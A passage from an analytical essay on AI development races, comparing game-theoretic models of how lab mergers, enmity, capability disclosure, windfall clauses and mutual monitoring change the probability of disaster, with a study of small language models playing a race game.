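If the prize is far away, teams care more about their everyday revenue, and the number of teams also matters because they share a market of fixed size while each safe team pays the full cost of its own precautions. Suppose the market is worth 6 per round, precautions cost each team 1, and nobody detects unsafe behaviour. After costs, two safe teams earn 4 together, whereas five earn only 1. An unsafe group of either size would earn 6 if it avoided a setback. Safety is therefore better for a group of two if the probability of a setback is above 33%, but for a group of five only if it is above 83%.

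In this situation, the dilemma is that teams may be more careful than is good for them as a group. This dilemma also grows with the number of teams. A merger reduces it by avoiding duplicate safety work rather than by easing competitive pressure.

These judgements about what is better count only the developers' own earnings. In the main version, a setback hurts only the unsafe team. In an extension, it also destroys some or all of the other racers' earnings, but the thresholds for a nearby prize stay the same. Neither version includes harm to people outside the race, so the finding that larger groups make safe behaviour harder to sustain is more useful for judging a merger than the finding that some unsafe races are good for the group.

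### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had large language models make the decisions in races between three, four or five companies. The rules were based on the model of Han and colleagues.

In every round, the companies simultaneously choose between safe development, which advances a company by 1, and unsafe development, which advances it by 1.5. A race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company furthest ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or shares it if there is a tie. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, if the winner was unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if it was sometimes safe. Losers keep their earnings from the rounds and face no risk of a setback.

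Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, played 180 of these races and made 6,120 decisions. All the companies in a race used the same model. They chose unsafe development at the following rates:

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models were least safe with four companies, but neither became steadily less safe as the number of companies rose. The difference between the two models was far larger than any difference between numbers of companies.

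GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development 84% of the time when it faced two rivals. In separate races between two companies, it did so about 55% of the time, and GPT-5-nano about 14%. Pham and colleagues warn that comparing the two sets of races cannot isolate the effect of an extra rival, because the races with more companies had no matching condition with two.

Even the races among three, four and five companies differ in more than the number of rivals, because the instructions get longer and the payoffs in each round change. The companies share a market worth 4 per round, and a safe company pays 1 for its precautions. If everyone is safe, each company earns 0.33 per round in a race of three, earns nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 in a race of five. Players in larger groups therefore have less reason to be safe, apart from having more rivals to beat. Each combination of model, group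 size and setback risk also had only ten races.

It is unclear how well such players understand the game. Pham and colleagues quizzed another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules and the state of play. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model can therefore recite the rules and produce a plausible series of moves without being able to follow the race, although this test does not show that the two OpenAI models made the same mistakes.

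The wording of the instructions also had a much larger effect than the number of companies. When the instructions described a company's executive as risk-averse, GPT-5.4-nano rarely chose unsafe development in races of three to five companies, whatever its position. With the most risk-seeking descriptions, it chose unsafe development almost every time. An experimenter could therefore produce nearly any level of safety by changing a sentence in the instructions, without changing the number of companies.

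Language models can still help show how a particular model behaves under particular rules and check whether a game is clear enough to give to people, but they cannot show how rival companies would respond to a merger. The human experiment that Pham and colleagues used for comparison, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had only two players in each race, so it cannot show the effect of removing a rival either. A more direct test would have people play otherwise identical races with two and three companies, with the same payoff for a safe round in both.

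## What lower enmity does, with or without a merger

When teams merge only by sharing payoffs, the enmity between them, *e*, changes but their number does not. The base model treats all reasons for enmity alike, so a firm that fears for its profits has the same *e* as a team that hates its rival if a rival's success would harm both equally.

Enmity also depends on how bad a firm expects a disaster to be. In the earlier example, the payoffs were 60 for winning, 0 for losing and −30 for a disaster. Compared with winning, the firm is 60 worse off if it loses and 90 worse off in a disaster, so its enmity is 60/90, or two thirds. If it came to expect −540 from a disaster, its enmity would fall to 60/600, or 0.1, even though it wanted the prize as much as before.

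A team can therefore detest its rival and still have almost no enmity in this sense. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project to build the atomic bomb. On hearing that a bomb might make the ocean explode, Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of humanity, which corresponds to an enmity of 0. He later decided he could accept a risk of about three in a million, which corresponds to an enmity only slightly above 0.

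### Trading enmity against the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues find that lower enmity always reduces the danger. There is no exception like the one in which removing a team makes the race more dangerous. The following disaster probabilities, from their formulas with a *μ* of 1, compare halving enmity with halving the number of teams:

| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
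|---|---|---|---|
| 4 teams, enmity 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 teams, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know no one's capability, including their own, their safety level is *μ*/(*en*), so only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters. Halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. Two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as ten teams with an enmity of 0.2.

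When each team knows only its own capability, its safety level depends on *e*(*n* − 1). This starts at 3, which gives each team a safety level of a quarter of its capability. Halving the number of teams lowers *e*(*n* − 1) to 1 and raises the safety level to half of capability. Halving enmity lowers it only to 1.5, which gives a safety level of two fifths of capability. But the winner of four teams tends to be more capable than the winner of two, and so more careful. This offsets nearly all of the difference, and the probability of disaster is 68% with half the enmity and 67% with half as many teams.

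When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. In the story of A, B and C, A leads B by one sixth. With an enmity of one half, A's safety level is one third, and halving enmity doubles it to two thirds. Closing C would not change A's safety level. Closing B would also raise it to two thirds, but only because A's lead over its nearest rival would double. In the last column of the table, the number of teams affects safety only by changing the leader's average lead.

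Lower enmity does not always bring the danger close to zero. With two teams and a *μ* of 1, the disaster probability reaches zero at an enmity of 0.5 if neither team knows either capability, and it approaches zero as enmity approaches zero if both teams know both capabilities. But if each team knows only its own capability, the probability falls from 67% to no less than 33% as enmity approaches zero.

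The remaining danger comes from each team's fear that a careless rival will win. Suppose enmity is 0.1 and a team's capability is 0.5. The team hardly minds losing to a careful rival, but it cannot count on the rival being careful. In equilibrium, it chooses a safety level of 0.45 and has an expected payoff of 0.53. If it took every precaution, its expected payoff would fall to 0.41, because it would lose even to weaker rivals, which take fewer precautions than it does.

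At an enmity of exactly 0, there is also an equilibrium in which every team takes every precaution, since no team could do better. Teams that share a payoff but make their own decisions may therefore also need to agree on a safety level, while a merged team with a single management can choose one itself.

### What a merger has to change

For enmity to fall, each member of a merger must value the others' success as it values its own. Suppose A and B agree to share the gains, but whichever finishes first keeps 60%. If they care only about their shares, each team gets a third less by losing than by winning, so the enmity between them is one third. If the winner keeps 75%, the enmity is two thirds. An unequal split can still remove enmity if it is the same whoever finishes first, such as 70% for A and 30% for B.

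Sharing profits may not be enough if the teams also want control over how people use the AI. The losing team would then need a say in those decisions too. A merger that gives the teams a common name but leaves returns and control with the winner does not change enmity. The White House accord is not a merger, but it also leaves the reward for winning intact. It commits its signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the audits could reduce risk, but that each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up.

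Partial payoff-sharing helps most when it includes the leader's closest rival. If A and B share payoffs fully while C stays out, B has no reason to overtake A, and A only has to stay ahead of C. Applying the base model's reasoning with a separate enmity for each pair then gives A a safety level of two thirds, the same as if B had closed. If A shares with C instead, B is still one month behind A, and A's safety level stays at one third.

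Sharing discoveries can also reduce the reward for coming first. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, they all slow down to the pace a common rule would set, partly because none can get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign rivals.

Sharing payoffs can delay the use of AI or speed it up. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit, as they would if they fully shared payoffs. Competition can make firms deploy AI too early because they want to be first, or too late because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk itself. Firms that shared their profits would have less reason to do either.

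### Enmity towards outsiders

A merger could lower enmity among its members while raising it between them and everyone else. C might accept losing to A or B alone but fear a joint project that could dominate the whole market. The base model cannot represent this because it has only one level of enmity. The following is therefore an inference from models in which the players' hostility can vary, none of which includes a merger.

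In Polborn's model, each player chooses how much to restrain its technology. Less restraint makes the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but the risk of a catastrophe for everyone depends on the least restrained technology. A player with more restraint than a rival could become stronger without adding to the risk by loosening its restraint to the rival's level. All the players therefore choose the same level in equilibrium, and that level depends only on the player that values winning most.

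If A and B came to value winning much less but C did not, the equilibrium would therefore stay the same. If C came to value winning more, all three could become more reckless. For example, suppose each player's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and each values winning as much as it fears a catastrophe. Under Polborn's condition, a level of restraint can last only if loosening it by 1% would lower the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at least 0.17%. If the value C places on winning doubles, the required drop rises to 0.27%, and levels of restraint that only just met the old threshold would collapse.

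Polborn also finds that two competitors can be more reckless than three or more when they value winning much less than they fear a catastrophe. A small gain in strength is more likely to change the winner when there are only two. So in this model, a merger that removes a competitor could undo some of the benefit of lower enmity.

Greater hostility could also change when an outsider deploys its technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states racing to use a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind uses the technology only if it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the state that is behind is capable enough, it cuts corners to try to win. A merger that alarmed a capable outsider could therefore lead it to take risks when it would otherwise have waited.

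### Pledging the prize in advance

A windfall clause can lower enmity too. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, every firm pledges a share *τ* of the prize to good causes. Firms may value those causes less than their own profits, so the model includes *donation enmity*, written here as *d*. It is 0 if a firm is as happy to give the money away as to keep it, and 1 if it considers giving the money away as bad as a disaster.

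The clause makes winning less valuable, but it also means that a firm loses less if a rival wins, since the pledged money goes to the same causes either way. Relative to the new value of winning, enmity falls to

*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

The rest of the base model stays the same. For two firms with public capabilities, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 2, the disaster probability is 23% without a clause. If they pledge half of the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, their effective enmity falls to 0.28 and the disaster probability to 13%. If they pledge all of it, effective enmity and the disaster probability both fall to zero.

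The full pledge also benefits the firms. Before they know their capabilities, each has an expected payoff of 0.58 without the pledge and 0.8 with it. They would benefit at any donation enmity up to about 0.4. In more dangerous races, they have more to gain from safety and would accept causes they like less. With five firms instead of two, the limit rises to 0.67. This is above their enmity towards each other, so they could benefit from the pledge even if they would rather see a rival win than give the prize away.

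Firms can also agree on a clause after their capabilities become public, and a partial pledge may then be enough. In the story, A leads B by one sixth and has a safety level of one third. At the same donation enmity of 0.2, a 71% pledge would let A take every precaution and still win, raising A's expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.86.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that firms would rarely want to withdraw from an early pledge once they learned their capabilities. However, a leader with a large enough lead would take every precaution anyway, so the clause would cost it money without making its AI safer. This happens in 56% of races in the two-firm example. The leader would often prefer to have no clause, so an early pledge would have to be binding.

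Enforcement could be hardest after a firm has won, when it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. The clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs. This prevents a firm from staying out while its rivals give their profits away, but it also lets any one firm block the arrangement by refusing. Finally, the prize must be something a firm can divide and give away, which is easier with profits than with military power or political control.

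### Cooperation without a merger

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask when companies will develop AI responsibly in the expectation that others will do the same. They identify five factors that make this more likely:

- *High trust*: each company is confident that the others will cooperate.
- *Shared upside*: all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
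- *Low exposure*: a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- *Low advantage*: a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- *Shared downside*: all of them do badly if nobody cooperates.

Sharing returns mainly affects exposure and advantage. Suppose two companies each get 5 if both are careful and 2 if neither is. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 6. Each company then does better by being careless, whatever the other does.

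If a careless company that gets ahead must give a quarter of its 6 to the careful one, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. Being careful is now better for a company that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If they split the 6 equally, being careful is better whatever the rival does. The companies need less trust because a careful company loses less when its rival is careless, and a careless company gains less when its rival is careful.

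A merger can also increase trust directly if each side's staff can inspect the other's work, and it can increase the shared upside if the combined project produces a better AI. But it does not change how bad a disaster would be for the companies, which is part of their shared downside.

Separate companies can also act on these factors. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, suggest joint safety research, outside oversight and rewards for high safety standards. They stress that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on research and products. They cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In the base model, keeping such a promise would remove one team from the race and give that team a stake in the leader's success.

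Reducing the harm that rivals do to each other can also reduce what they both lose by racing, which makes a slowdown harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at a rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at a rate *β* with its rival's. Suppose *α* is 2, the safety threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development, and disaster occurs at a constant rate above the threshold. If *β* is 1, the firms can sustain a permanent slowdown only if the disaster rate is at least 0.5. If *β* is 1.5, a rate of 0.25 is enough.

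The firms can sustain a slowdown at lower risk because racing is less profitable when each firm's progress hurts the other more. Greater rivalry makes mutual restraint possible in more cases, the opposite of what enmity does in the base model. This is because these firms can respond to each other, unlike the teams in the base model. But racing also remains an equilibrium at any rate up to 1 for either value of *β*.

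### When a team would prefer a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues exclude enmities above 1, but most of the base model's reasoning still works there. With two teams and a *μ* of 1, raising enmity from 1 to 2 increases the disaster probability from 50% to 75% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and from 67% to 78% if each team knows only its own.

If all capabilities are public, the disaster probability stays at 67% for any enmity of 1 or more. At an enmity of 1, the runner-up has already dropped all its precautions, so becoming more hostile puts no more pressure on the leader, whose safety level stays equal to its lead. Reconciliation would therefore make the race safer only if it brought enmity below 1.

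Very high enmity also removes the teams' shared interest in safety. If two teams with an enmity of 2.5 both took every precaution, each would have an even chance of getting 1 for winning or −1.5 for losing, an average of −0.25. A certain disaster is worth 0, so both would prefer it to a safe race. With two teams, this preference arises at any enmity above 2. With five, it arises above 1.25, because each team is more likely to lose.

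Such teams would have reason to reject a safety agreement and to sabotage whoever was ahead. The base model does not include sabotage, so its formulas probably understate the danger at these levels. A merger could still help by lowering enmity, but the teams would have to agree to it, and a promise of greater safety would not persuade them.

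## What better information about rivals does

Teams that merge learn how capable their former rivals are, and teams that only discuss a merger may learn nearly as much. In the base model, this knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They call this an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from knowledge.

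A race is safer when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because every team then behaves like an average team. In a two-team race, each team has an even chance of winning without cutting precautions further, so it has a lot to lose from a more dangerous AI. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose, because it will rarely win anyway. A team that learns its rival is just behind has to give up precautions to stay ahead.

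It is less obvious whether teams that know their own capabilities should also know each other's. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these disaster probabilities for two teams with an enmity of 0.5:

| *μ* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
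| 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |

Publishing all capabilities makes the race safer when *μ* is low and more dangerous when *μ* is high. At a *μ* of 10, publishing them makes the danger more than six times as great.

### Weak winners and close rivals

At this enmity, a team that knows only its own capability skips precautions if that capability is below the cutoff of 1.5, and not otherwise. The most capable team wins, so a careless team can win only if both teams are below 1.5. When *μ* is 10, the chance that both are below it is (1.5/10)², or 2.25%. These winners cause a disaster one time in three on average, which gives the 0.8% in the table.

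When all capabilities are public, even a very capable leader skips precautions if its rival is less than *e* behind. When *μ* is 10, two teams are within 0.5 of each other 9.75% of the time, and about half of those close races end in disaster.

If teams know only their own capabilities, doubling *μ* to 20 cuts the danger to a quarter, because it halves each team's chance of being below 1.5 and both teams have to be below it. If they also know each other's capabilities, the danger only halves, because it depends on the chance that the two teams are close together. With *n* teams, Armstrong and colleagues find that at high values of *μ* the danger shrinks in proportion to 1/*μ*ⁿ if teams know only their own capabilities, and to 1/*μ* if they know everyone's. The difference grows with the number of teams. With five teams and a *μ* of 10, the probability of disaster is 0.04% if teams know only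 their own capabilities and 12% if they know everyone's.

Public information is safer when *μ* and enmity are both low. With two teams and *μ* below the enmity level *e*, the probability of disaster is 1 − 2*μ*/[3(1 + *e*)] if each team knows only its own capability and 1 − *μ*/(3*e*) if all capabilities are public. The second probability is lower whenever *e* is below 1. A team that can't see its rival's capability has to worry that a careless rival will win and cause a disaster, even if it hardly minds losing. If it can see that the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, it can safely let the leader win.

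For enmities up to about 0.62, public information remains safer for two teams as long as *μ* is below

[(1 + *e*)² + *e*²]/(3*e*).

This limit is 1.7 at an enmity of 0.5 and 4.1 at 0.1. At an enmity of 1, public information is never safer. (Emery-Xu and colleagues print the first square in the condition as a cube, but the 2013 formulas give a square.)

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when *μ* and enmity are both low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams may need to reach an agreement.

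### How surely a small lead wins

These results assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, test what happens when luck also plays a part. In their model of two states, a state with a score of *k*₁ beats a rival with a score of *k*₂ with probability

1/(1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)]),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *m* is 0, the winner is random, and the base model is the opposite extreme. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses the same type of formula.

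Decisiveness is low when researchers have to search through many ideas without knowing which will work, and high when a new technology refines an existing one. It can also change during a race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, estimates in 1939 and 1940 of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the United States greatly increased its spending. It later went ahead with the Trinity test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But the war also intensified over these years, so greater enmity could explain part of the change.

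In this model, disclosure leads teams to compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but to cut precautions drastically if they discover that they are close. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness.

Solving the model for two teams with an enmity of 1 and public capabilities gives the following disaster probabilities:

| Decisiveness | Equal capabilities | One team ahead by 0.5 |
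|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 47% |
| 10 | 80% | 58% |
| No limit | 100% | 50% |

With equal capabilities, each team's safety level is 2/(*me*), capped at 1. If the slightest lead guarantees victory, equal teams drop all their precautions. At a decisiveness of 5, a small cut in precautions improves a team's chances only a little, so both teams keep 40% of their precautions. Discovering that a rival is close therefore does far less harm when luck helps decide the winner.

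Luck changes the danger much less when one team is well ahead. At a decisiveness of 10, the danger is slightly higher than in the limit, because the weaker team wins about one race in five and takes only 13% of the full precautions.

Luck affects a race more when capabilities are public than when teams know only their own. In the limit, when capabilities are public, the leader uses its entire lead for precautions, so the two teams' scores end up almost equal. A little luck then makes the result close to a coin toss, and cutting precautions no longer secures a win. When teams know only their own capabilities, a gap usually remains between their scores, so the same amount of luck changes fewer results and gives the teams less reason to restore precautions.

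Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 in score wins about 65% of the time. In the low-*μ*, low-enmity region, however, public information is safer even in the limit of high decisiveness. The main example lies almost exactly on the edge of that region, and the base model's formulas give it a disaster probability of 49% with either public or private information.

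The advantage of complete ignorance is more robust, because at every level of decisiveness, a race in which teams know no one's capabilities, including their own, is at least as safe as one in which each team knows only its own. But Emery-Xu and colleagues consider complete ignorance unrealistic, since states usually have some idea of how to build a new technology. They think most real races are closer to the second case, private information, because they often involve closely guarded secrets.

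### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with four cases from the Cold War:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Missile race: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

During the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's stock of intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by rapidly building more. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had 40. By 1965, the American total had passed 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its capabilities.

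The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme low priority, sped it up. South Africa avoided such a reaction by building nuclear weapons in secret. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries can see how far they are behind the nuclear powers, and countries such as Argentina and Brazil have chosen not to race.

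These cases show how each effect could work, but they are weak evidence for the model. In the missile race, the Americans held a false belief about the Soviet Union, whereas in the model, teams with private information know the true range of their rival's capabilities. Countries that join the treaty also gain access to peaceful nuclear technology, and they risk retaliation if they build weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other technology races.

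Learning that a rival is far ahead may not make the weaker side more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, a wider gap lowers the danger when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people take more risks when they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analysed the choices of 338 people racing in pairs and found that those who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. When both players had just chosen safe development, each additional step of lead lowered a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result comes from an exploratory analysis done after the data had failed to support the study's planned hypotheses, and it is not statistically significant when players' first moves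 are excluded. The rival's last move predicted players' choices more reliably than their position in the race, as people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so.

All the pairs played with the same information, so the experiment can't show what disclosure would do. But it suggests that the calming effect of a wide gap depends on the weaker side accepting defeat, which people may not do.

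### When the loser's precautions also count

When Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's safety level as well as the winner's, the race becomes more dangerous as they give the loser's safety level more weight, regardless of what the teams know about each other.

Teams with no information give up a fraction of their precautions equal to the loser's weight multiplied by enmity. If that weight is one half, teams with an enmity of 1 give up half of their precautions, as in the earlier example, but teams with an enmity of 0.5 give up a quarter. Precautions now also make a rival's success safer, which matters more to less hostile teams.

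Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with air pollution. Since 1985, countries have cut their sulphur emissions far more than their nitrogen oxide emissions, because more of the benefit of cutting sulphur goes to the country that cuts it.

When each team knows only its own capability and enmity is below 1, weak teams become more careful, because their precautions matter even if they lose. Moderately strong teams then take the largest risks, and they are also more likely to win. For races with public capabilities, Emery-Xu and colleagues rely on simulations at decisiveness levels of 5 and 10. At both levels, the danger rises steadily with the loser's weight.

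### Watching a rival during the race

In the models so far, teams receive information once and then make a single choice, so they can't use it to check whether a rival is keeping a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment and can use information to check on each other, which makes cooperation easier.

The safest way for the firms to make progress in this model is *pacing*, which means advancing only as fast as the safety threshold rises. Let *g* be the speed of the threshold as a share of the firms' maximum speed, and let *α* and *β* again be the rates at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. If there is a constant disaster rate *λ* above the threshold, the possible equilibria depend on *λ*:

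| Disaster rate | Pacing profile | Racing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | No permanent pacing | Equilibrium |
| Between the two limits | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

In the earlier example, where *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If the danger increases with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with the constant rate that would make racing equally profitable.

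Below the lower limit, a firm would do better by racing than by pacing forever, whatever its rival did. Above the upper limit, racing is so dangerous that a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down benefits only if its rival stops racing once it catches up.

Pacing is easier to sustain when each firm can see at once if the other speeds up. But AI companies can use a new model internally before releasing it, and rivals may not know how capable it is. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between a model's development and its release. A firm can then race in secret until it releases the first model it developed at the faster pace. By then its rival can't close the gap, because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed.

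In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the values above and the discount rate of 3 from Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the longest lag that allows pacing is 0.09 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.6, 0.27 at a rate of 0.75 and 0.61 at a rate of 0.9. If one unit were a year, these would be about one, three and seven months. At disaster rates of 1 or more, the firms can sustain pacing with any lag, and at rates below 0.5 they can't sustain it at all. These figures only illustrate the relationship, since nobody has measured these quantities for real companies.

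Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside organisation such as METR, which evaluates AI models, track their internal progress. This would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because in the version of the model with a lag, both firms racing remains an equilibrium however short the lag is.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related problem in which each firm can permanently stop developing, but its rival finds out only after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In their numerical example, monitoring would have to be very slow for this to happen. The delay has to average more than 15 units of time, while a disaster would take only one unit on average if the firms kept going.

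Faster monitoring can also backfire if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. A firm may then prefer to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what it loses by waiting. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can agree to stop together if news takes 2.5 units of time on average to arrive, but not if it takes one unit. If it takes half a unit, a firm does better by stopping first, because a willing rival would soon follow.

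With these payoffs, this reversal occurs only if each firm thinks there is a roughly 7% to 12% chance that its rival is willing to stop, which is unusually deep distrust.

### What members and outsiders know after a merger

None of these models includes a merger, so their implications for one are inferences. In the simplest case, a complete merger unites the teams' interests. Members may learn everything about each other's capabilities, but this knowledge can't make them race because they have no rival to overtake. They can use it to choose the best approach.

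After a partial merger, the important question is what the merged project and the outsiders know about each other. Suppose there are three teams with an enmity of 0.5, each knowing only its own capability, and a merger simply removes one. The disaster probability depends on whether the remaining two then learn each other's capabilities:

| *μ* | Three teams, own capability known | Two teams, own capability known | Two teams, all capabilities known |
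|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 3% | 5% | 12% |

In both rows, the change in information has a larger effect than the loss of a team. Disclosure adds to the merger's benefit when *μ* is 1 and to its harm when *μ* is 4.

These figures assume a fully decisive race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. If luck matters more, disclosure is more likely to help. If losing teams can also cause disasters, the outsider's precautions matter even when the merged project is almost certain to win.

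Fudenberg and Koh's work also suggests that a merger can remove the lag between its members, who can inspect each other's unreleased models, but not the lag between the project and an outsider. If the merged project became more secretive than its members had been, it could have more trouble agreeing on a slowdown with the remaining rival.

Knowing a rival's capability is also different from receiving its findings. Learning that A needs ten months doesn't make B faster, but learning how A plans to do the work might. In the story, A leads B by one month, and with public capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, A's safety level is one third. If B used A's findings to save half a month, A's lead would halve and its safety level would fall to one sixth. If A used B's findings to save a month, its lead would double and its safety level would rise to two thirds. An exchange that saved both teams the same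 amount of time would leave A's safety level unchanged.

Spying can reveal both a rival's progress and its findings. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that espionage sped up the Soviet atomic bomb programme by a year or two, which means that the spies brought back usable findings as well as news of American progress. Gan's result that laboratories slow down when they publish everything immediately also concerns findings, so it does not show that revealing capabilities alone would have the same effect.

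### When merger talks fail

Teams will probably want to examine each other's work before they merge. If the merger talks then collapse, they return to the race knowing more. According to the base model, this could be very harmful or very helpful, depending on what they have learned.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 2. One team has a capability of 1.2. Knowing only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster if it wins. During merger talks, it learns that its rival has a capability of 1.1. If the talks fail, it can keep a safety level of only 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Had the rival's capability turned out to be 0.6, the team could have taken every precaution, and the chance of disaster would have fallen to zero.

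Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, failed talks raise the disaster probability from 19% to 23%, but at a *μ* of 1 they would lower it from 56% to 42%. Failed talks are therefore most dangerous for closely matched teams, which can't know they are closely matched until they exchange the information.

If an outsider is also racing, the two teams know each other's capabilities but not the outsider's, and the outsider knows only its own. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues do not cover this mixture of public and private information. If the outsider is weak, the result should be close to that of a race between two teams with public capabilities. If the outsider is strong, the two teams still have to guess how careful they can be without losing the race.

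Teams could limit the harm by agreeing on binding terms before they disclose anything technical, or by having a third party examine both sides and keep the details confidential. They could also keep some form of inspection in place if the talks fail, because a single exchange of information soon goes out of date and doesn't let either team detect later acceleration. Continued inspection would shorten the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so the two teams might still slow down together while remaining rivals.

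## Which motives for haste survive a merger

A complete merger removes the need to beat rivals, but a project may still hurry for other reasons. Gan's model helps separate these motives because each has its own term in the formula for a laboratory's speed.

The model covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. A laboratory that does more capability research finishes sooner, but its safety researchers have less time to learn before each new level of capability arrives.

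The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe may strike. Added up over the takeoff period, it gives a total, *H*, and the disaster probability is 1 − e^(−*H*). A total of 1.39, for example, means a disaster probability of 75%. Each laboratory tries to maximise

e^(−*H̄*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *Πp*).

The first factor is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, where *H̄* is the average of the laboratories' totals. The second factor discounts the payoff at a monthly rate *r* over the *T* months the laboratory takes. *B* is the value of a surviving laboratory, and *Π* is an extra prize for commercial leadership, which the laboratory wins with probability *p*. Each month of head start multiplies the laboratory's odds of beating a rival by e^*κ*, so *κ* (kappa) measures how decisive a head start is.

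### What a month of delay has to achieve

A laboratory that slows down gives up the benefits of finishing sooner but lowers the chance of catastrophe. Its *hurdle* is the smallest reduction in that chance for which it would accept one more month of delay.

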